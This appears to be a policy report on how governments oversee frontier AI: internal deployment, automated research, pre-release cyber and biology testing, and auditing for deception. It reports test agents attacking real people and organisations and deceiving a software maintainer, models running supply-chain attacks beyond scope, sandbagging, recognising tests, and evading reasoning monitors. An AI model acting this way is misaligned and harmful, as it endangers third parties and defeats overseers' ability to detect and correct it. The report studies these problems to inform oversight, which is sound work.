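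Even a better report depends on the company's honesty. Kwon and Casper discuss stronger measures, including auditable logs of changes to a model, access to the underlying test data, and regular inspections. A law could define which uses it covers by what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, or by whether the total computing power used to run the model exceeds a threshold. The threshold would be easier to verify, but a harmless system might exceed it while a dangerous one stayed below.

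Companies could also be required to disclose their internal models by releasing them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require the company to release the model publicly for at least 90 days before using it for this purpose, so that outsiders have time to find its faults. However, if the employees who spoke to Mills are right about the danger, Patel's rule would force companies to choose between releasing an unsafe model and not using it to develop the next one. Giving government testers access during the waiting period would avoid that choice, but far fewer people would examine the model.

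### When AI speeds up AI research

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems write code, run experiments and eventually choose research directions for their successors. This is the hardest kind of internal deployment for a government to follow, because a company could make several large advances without releasing anything.

Suppose a company needs six months to develop each new generation of models. If its internal models quadruple the pace of research, a generation would take about six weeks, and two generations could pass between quarterly filings. An authority that learned of a dangerous ability from the second filing might already be two generations behind. It would have less warning even if the company met every reporting deadline.

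IFP reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 in which they claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research and asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will happen by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR puts the automation of more than 99% of AI research tasks at 2032.

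OpenAI mainly measures itself against two goals from Sam Altman, an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so a person still has to decide which questions are worth studying.

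Anthropic has tried to measure some of that judgement. According to IFP, it tracked its models for eight months on open-ended tasks from its technical staff, where the model had to choose an approach without a clear specification, and found rapid improvement. In a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. Two people are a very small comparison group, and the project had a measurable goal, which much research lacks.

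The evidence on whether automation has accelerated overall progress is mixed. Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models began a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. AI companies could be automating more of their research while progress continues at its old pace, perhaps because gains are becoming harder to find or experiments still take time to run. IFP thinks even full automation might only sustain the current trend.

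### Checking a company's claims

The most widely quoted figures can mislead a government. Amodei said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, but this does not show how much faster the company's research became. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes

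0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.64

of its original time, so research is about 1.6 times faster. A government that looked only at the share of code would greatly overestimate the acceleration.

Better evidence would come from several measures together. Delaney and colleagues suggest comparing how teams of people, AI systems, and people working with AI perform on matched research tasks. They would also have companies report how much computing power they use on experiments designed by AI and by people, and how much less they need each year to reach the same performance. IFP would add how often people intervene in each type of task and how much internal and public models differ in performance. An inspector would also need the original records to draw a random sample of tasks and check whether the company had counted them fairly. Every company would have to use the same definitions, or a government could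 not compare one company's "intern" with another's.

US federal and state laws place minimal requirements on companies to publish AI research metrics, according to IFP. It doesn't want Congress to add any, and would rely on companies to publish the metrics voluntarily. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how models should behave. It also wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to place staff inside frontier companies, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. These staff could learn about an acceleration in AI research much sooner than officials waiting for quarterly summaries, if the companies gave them access to the relevant teams and logs.

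Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would require companies to give the government some of this information. The FRONTIER Act would require regular confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, much as California does. The AI Incident Reporting Act would come closer to alerting the government to automated research, because it would require reports on internal models, including any that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially accelerate AI development. A model that accelerated development just as much while following a researcher's instructions might fall outside that clause, even though it would shorten the government's lead time by the same amount.

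## What can government testers find before a model is released?

Even a candid report on an internal model contains only what its developer chose to measure. A government with testing access can take its own measurements. UK AISI and the American centre CAISI do most of this work before release, but neither can force a company to hand over a model.

### How a test works

A test starts with an agreement between the government and the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing by the U.S. government in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the terms, or what it might do about a worrying result. UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. In its first year, it focused on models likely to match or surpass the best available at the time.

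The developer then supplies a version of the model, often an unfinished one, which may differ from the version released to the public. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before the mid-November launch, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. OpenAI responded to the results by saying it had released the model with stricter safeguards, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports.

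Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get from it. If testers switch the safeguards off, they can see what would be available to someone who stole the weights or to an employee with an unfiltered copy. Those results may also apply to an outsider who defeats the safeguards. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for defeating the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

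The simplest tasks are exam questions. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain many such steps. For biology, researchers can also watch people attempt laboratory work with a model's help.

Testers limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can read and write. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for its shorter cyber tasks, so that it can compare models over time, and up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. Performance was still improving at the higher limit, so an attacker with more money might achieve more with the same model.

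According to TRT Haber, the British prime minister saw the findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before UK AISI published them on 1 December. By then the model had been on sale for two weeks.

### Ability and tendency

Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. In a test of ability, a single success can show that the model can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have used poor tools or stopped too early, or the model may have held back.

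Tests of tendency need far more runs, since a model might misbehave only rarely. Suppose that an agent attacks an outsider in one run out of 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one attack in 122 runs is

1 − 0.9999¹²² ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2%.

If a model attacks in one of every 10,000 runs, customers who start a million runs can expect about 100 attacks. To measure how often a model would attack, testers also need conditions that resemble real use. But a model that breaks into a realistic network has shown its skill, even if it thought it was being tested.

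UK AISI has tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety, and in July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating also makes capability scores harder to interpret, because a model that finds a shortcut may get credit for solving a problem it avoided.

### The network ranges

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

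Anthropic later supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to finish.

Ten attempts per version give only a rough measure of skill. If the two versions were equally skilled and nine of their twenty attempts at The Last Ones succeeded, the later version would have at least six of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower makes chance a less likely explanation. A government that had tested only the earlier version would therefore have underestimated the model, even though both versions had the same name.

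Both ranges were easy targets in some respects, because they had no active defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. According to Diario TI, the builders did not deliberately include a route to the target, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try.

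| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
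| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. One standard Windows protection was also off, the network was small, and no security team was watching it. But a larger budget or human guidance might have produced stronger attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any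 hardened organisation.

The public learned what GPT-6 Astra could do on Zero Energy 89 days after OpenAI published the model's system card on 3 September. Officials may have known sooner, but a tester can give early warning only if a hard enough test is ready when the model arrives. Preparing such tests in time is becoming difficult. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. At the February rate, the length would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

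Mythos Preview also completed the six longest tasks in the institute's set of shorter cyber tasks on every attempt. Once a model passes every task, testers can't tell how far its abilities exceed what the tasks require.

### An accident during a government test

In July 2026, UK AISI had an accident much like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. It was comparing two cyber ranges by testing seven models on them in 122 runs. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

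In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says investigators have found no resulting real-world harm, but that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do the same elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

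The testers had also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Investigators could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days. By comparison, Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false police tip. The institute, a government body, detected the accident first, but on its own systems, where it had the logs and could switch off the machines. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked.

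UK AISI has since restricted internet access in its ranges and begun adding live monitoring and checking past tests for similar behaviour. Restricting access could make the ranges less realistic, and a fully closed range might not have revealed this behaviour.

### The September test of GPT-6 Astra

Testers can get around that problem with a simulated internet. UK AISI used one before GPT-6 Astra's release, again with the cyber filters off, to test whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its task. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people then use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

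Unclear instructions may explain part of the result. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The testers then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated outside target, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the attacks.

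OpenAI's own testing suggested the opposite. The company built an evaluation based on the Hugging Face breach, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and tests whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, and calls Astra its "most aligned model". Both sets of results could be correct, because a developer that knows about a failure can correct it, and the model may then pass a test based on that failure while a related failure persists.

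Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone who relied on the company's 0% result would have concluded that the newer model was safer than the old one in this respect, but the government's test gave a reason to doubt it.

That test also has a serious limitation, because the model may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. The institute concluded only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. It published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the system card came out.

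### The slow evidence from biology

A computer can run a cyber test overnight, but lab tests in biology have to wait for cells to grow, so testers often begin biology testing with written questions. In 2024, a model outperformed people with doctorates in biology on UK AISI's private question set for the first time, and later models have far surpassed those experts.

Written knowledge does not establish that a novice could do the work. UK AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, offered more direct evidence. It found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Carrying out the work still takes more than a feasible protocol.

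In a randomised trial in mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some without. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on the trial's main measure, but their data were compatible with a wide range of effects.

Some invented numbers show why a trial of this size can leave so much open. Split evenly, 153 people make groups of 76 and 77. Suppose that 5% of each group, about four people, complete a hard procedure. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is then

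1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/76 + 1/77)) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points.

Such a result would be compatible with AI providing no benefit, but also with AI more than doubling novices' success rate, from 5% to 12%. An official would therefore be wrong to read "no significant difference" as "no danger".

The researchers published the trial in February 2026, after developers had replaced the models it used with stronger ones. No comparable trial of 2026 models is known. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about later models.

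A trial like this cannot fit into the few days or weeks before a release. It may be most useful for checking the faster tests. If people get better laboratory results with models that score higher on written questions, officials can take a jump in those scores more seriously. If they don't, officials will have to judge a new model on evidence that is indirect or out of date.

### Thirty days of access in the United States

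Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme under which national security agencies measure the hacking ability of new models against a classified standard. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline.

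Thirty days is enough for a range like Zero Energy. But the period ends when a model is first released outside the company, and staff may start using the model well before that. Partners got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if the scheme had applied, the period could have started on 8 March. Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February.

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. They would be less independent of the government, since they work under Defense Department contracts, but a second group of experts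 could at least notice a badly designed test.

The threshold also considers only hacking ability, so a model that gave unusual help with a pathogen but had ordinary hacking skills might never become a covered model. CAISI's separate agreements do extend to biological and chemical weapons, so catching such a model before release depends largely on what that centre can do.

### Who tests the models, and who reads the results?

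CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Running the models is relatively inexpensive. At the median price, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at the Zero Energy range would have cost about $2,000. But building a new range takes months of skilled work, and a small centre has to choose between that and examining the latest model. IFP's proposed minimum of $84 million a year would give CAISSI roughly the same budget as UK AISI.

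The centre also lacks a permanent head. In April 2026, the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic employee, within days of his arrival. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor resigned after a few months.

In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. It continued to test models internally. One result became public in July, when UK AISI posted a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The framework was ready by August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research.

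Officials can still act on the centre's findings when it does not publish them. Some findings should stay secret, because a detailed account of a model's hacking ability could help attackers. But without publication, outside researchers can no longer check the centre's methods, and other governments and companies learn nothing they could use to protect themselves.

The centre's informal line to the White House may soon become formal. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would strengthen the critics' fear that officials could mute the centre's findings, and the president's staff could also exaggerate a finding about a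 company they were fighting. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but outsiders would have trouble telling because the reports are unpublished.

City AM reported in September 2026 that the United States had asked to test new models before Britain does. If developers agree and keep the period before release short, UK AISI could get less time with each model. The public would then learn less about the models too, because UK AISI publishes much of its work. The institute is not fully independent, since it is part of a government department and relies on developers for access to their models.

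The EU AI Office has had a stronger legal position since August 2026, because companies cannot simply decline its evaluations. This power mainly serves to enforce the AI Act on models the Act already covers, often after their release. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. On a generous reading, either two days of ordinary queries or a month with an unfiltered model could qualify, though only the month with an unfiltered model would allow a test like Zero Energy.

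### Which dangers can a pre-release test reveal?

Tests before release are most useful against misuse, because they can show that a model has a dangerous ability before criminals can use it. Defenders can then prepare, even if the government cannot block the release. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours. That advice would have been more useful before the models went on sale.

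The tests can also reveal signs of misalignment, as they did with GPT-6 Astra, but mostly of kinds that testers already know to look for. UK AISI knew from earlier incidents to look for unsanctioned attacks on outside software. It says that how to detect failures no previous model has shown is an "urgent and open technical question".

Accidents during training usually happen before a government tester sees the model. OpenAI, for example, would have had no reason to submit the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face breach for a pre-release test. Earlier access could have helped, because a developer that knows its model can get through a hardened network has a reason to isolate it much more carefully.

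A power grab depends on what a model's owners want, which does not affect the model's test score. GPT-6.2 Astra would solve Zero Energy just as well for a company checking its own defences as for officials who wanted to read their opponents' messages. To tell these uses apart, an authority would need to know who can use the unfiltered version and what they ask it to do.

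## Can testing catch a system that behaves well because it is being tested?

GPT-6 Astra may have recognized that UK AISI's September test was a simulation, and the same doubt applies to any test of a model's conduct. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." A misaligned system with this ability could behave well during testing and pursue its own aims afterwards. It could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so that testers underestimate it. A system that did both would produce the same test results as an honest model of modest ability.

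### What a pass is worth

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are deceptive. Honest models pass a test of conduct 95% of the time. Deceptive ones usually recognise the test, and pass 80% of the time. So 855 of the 900 honest models pass, along with 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that a model is deceptive after it has passed:

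(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 8.6%.

The pass lowers the probability that the model is deceptive only slightly, from 10% to 8.6%. If deceptive models could not recognise the test and just 10% of them passed, a pass would lower that probability to about 1.2%. If they recognised every test and passed as often as honest models do, a pass would leave it at 10%.

A failure is more informative than a pass. Twenty deceptive models and 45 honest ones fail, so a model that fails has a 31% chance of being deceptive. But an authority that treated every failure as proof of deception would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

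Repeating the test helps only if each result is independent of the others. Ten independent passes would bring the probability that a model is deceptive down to about 2%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. In the extreme case, where the same 80 deceptive models and the same 855 honest ones pass every time, ten passes lower the probability no further than one does.

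Nobody knows what share of models are deceptive or how often deceptive ones would pass the tests. But the calculation shows that testers need evidence a deceptive model could not easily fake.

### Do models recognise tests?

Models have recognised some tests since at least 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reasoned, unprompted, that it was being tested on its ability to find information. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites that case and a later finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often work out the precise purpose of an alignment test.

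In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models therefore distinguished the test from real work, but imperfectly, since they also suspected a test in some real sessions. These figures count only suspicions that a model wrote down, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

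A model may recognize a test without writing that it has, so researchers can look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this with six open-weight models, using a simple classifier to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would identify which was the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is modest, and the classifier may have relied partly on differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

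A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a training method meant to reduce covert misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training cut deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often noted that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

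This is good evidence that a model can appear better behaved in tests than it is. It is much weaker evidence that a model intends to deceive anyone, because the model may have learned to be cautious in scenarios like these. Either way, a government relying on the test has the same practical problem.

The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He also notes that some biology scores fell slightly and worries about sandbagging, though he says this is more a general concern than a response to these scores. A small drop could equally come from chance or a change in training.

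### Hiding an ability

UK AISI tried to find out whether testers could tell sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from genuine weakness. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and another investigated them. Two of the models had learned to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. The first team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

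The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

They then received 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. A single worked example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

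A government that wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon may not need to find out whether the model is deliberately underperforming in tests. It can train the model on a few correct answers and then measure how dangerous it is. Testers need those answers, and much more access to the model than sending queries requires. This method doesn't work for tests of conduct, because training a model to behave well in an exercise doesn't show how it would have behaved outside one.

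The contest involved only one team of investigators and very few models. Taylor and colleagues also point out that people had trained the sandbagging models to underperform, so the models had not chosen to do it themselves. A system that reasoned its way into sandbagging might be easier to catch, since its reasoning could reveal what it was doing. But it might also adapt to the investigators' methods, which these models could not do.

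### Searching for a planted behaviour

An audit can also look for a hidden objective directly. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams with different levels of access to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The exercise showed that investigators could uncover an objective they didn't know in advance, but one model and four teams were too few to measure how much each kind of access helped.

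Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and was trained further not to confess. An AI investigator, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58% when a second model helped by generating many varied prompts and asking the target to continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Neither method required access to the target's internal workings.

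Interpretability tools, which examine how a neural network produces its answers, helped less than tools that did not look inside the model. On the easier models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with examples of the behaviour, they made almost no difference. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%.

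The results were disappointing partly because the investigator sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate useful signals from noise, or saw the right evidence without drawing the right conclusion. Skilled people might do better with the same access, so the study is not a reason to deny testers a model's weights. It does suggest that testers with access to the weights will not find a hidden aim unless they know how to use that access.

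The benchmark also made the investigators' task easier, because every model in it was hiding something and they could never wrongly flag an innocent one. Such false positives were the most common mistake in UK AISI's contest.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, may mention a plan that the final answer leaves out, so developers use other models to monitor it. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

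A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, Exame reports. DeepSeek R1 mentioned them 39% of the time. Leaving out a hint does not make the whole explanation false, because the hint can still shape the written steps.

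A model that could deliberately shape its reasoning would be a more serious problem for monitoring. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model instructions about how to reason, such as solving a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of long chains of reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI called the wider results encouraging because a model that cannot steer its reasoning will struggle to disguise a plan.

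Six months later, the results were much worse. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the success rates for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens as 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, a rise that took only two model generations. The March figure is not directly comparable because it came from longer chains, which are harder to control.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In some successful simulated attacks, the model wrote no reasoning at all, so a monitor could examine only the model's actions.

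Most of this evidence shows what the model could do when told to, and OpenAI says it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment.

However, the two findings are hard to separate. If the flagging system relied on the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. For example, if monitors caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 45% of GPT-6 Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured the newer model, so weaker detection probably does not explain the whole difference.

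OpenAI later studied why its models' reasoning had become less revealing. The causes included the models' design, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as the models' greater ability, according to Inc. Russia. In some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Longer reasoning is easier to check but costs more to produce, so a company that serves millions of requests has a commercial reason to shorten it.

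Reading a system's reasoning can even mislead a monitor. UK AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's simulated actions. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame. A plausible explanation may have made a forbidden action seem acceptable, but OpenAI's system card gave neither a cause nor the number of records. In other experiments, the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed. A cautious tester would judge the actions first and read the explanation afterwards.

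### Assessors inside OpenAI

If a model can pass tests and control what it writes, investigators need evidence that it did not produce for them, such as its training data and records of its ordinary work. The need for such evidence is the main argument for placing outside assessors inside a company.

Outside testers have usually had much less access. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) queried the model remotely, including a version with fewer safeguards, and could read its raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions, but its legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

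OpenAI gave outside evaluators deeper access between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to study its monitoring system, and the two could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. Tests of the model's behaviour would not have exposed a weakness like this. OpenAI says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

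On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can receive source code, training data, monitoring records and versions of a model from different stages of training.

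| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would catch them | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers one training run at first |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
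| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment addresses deception most directly. Its team of six will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A deceptive model could influence test results, but it would have much less influence over the records of how OpenAI trained it. After the results for GPT-6 Astra, the claim about reasoning may be the hardest to support.

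These pilots are short, and the assessors have much less access than an employee does. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they cannot use the company's internal messaging system, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI objected that the arrangement would make it easy to hide unwelcome facts. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's promise.

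Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI keeps too much control over whom the assessors meet and what they see. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the agreements support much of its criticism. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Companies have reason to be cautious because an assessor might later work for a rival. They could address this risk with supervised computers and strict confidentiality, as OpenAI did in the summer, without choosing which employees may speak to assessors.

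More access also gives auditors more material than a few people can read. METR's investigators had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face breach to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An audit for deception could therefore depend on models that may have the same weaknesses as the model being audited.

### What reaches the government

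The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The auditors will report to a committee of each company's own board, and not to the government by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA reports that the companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

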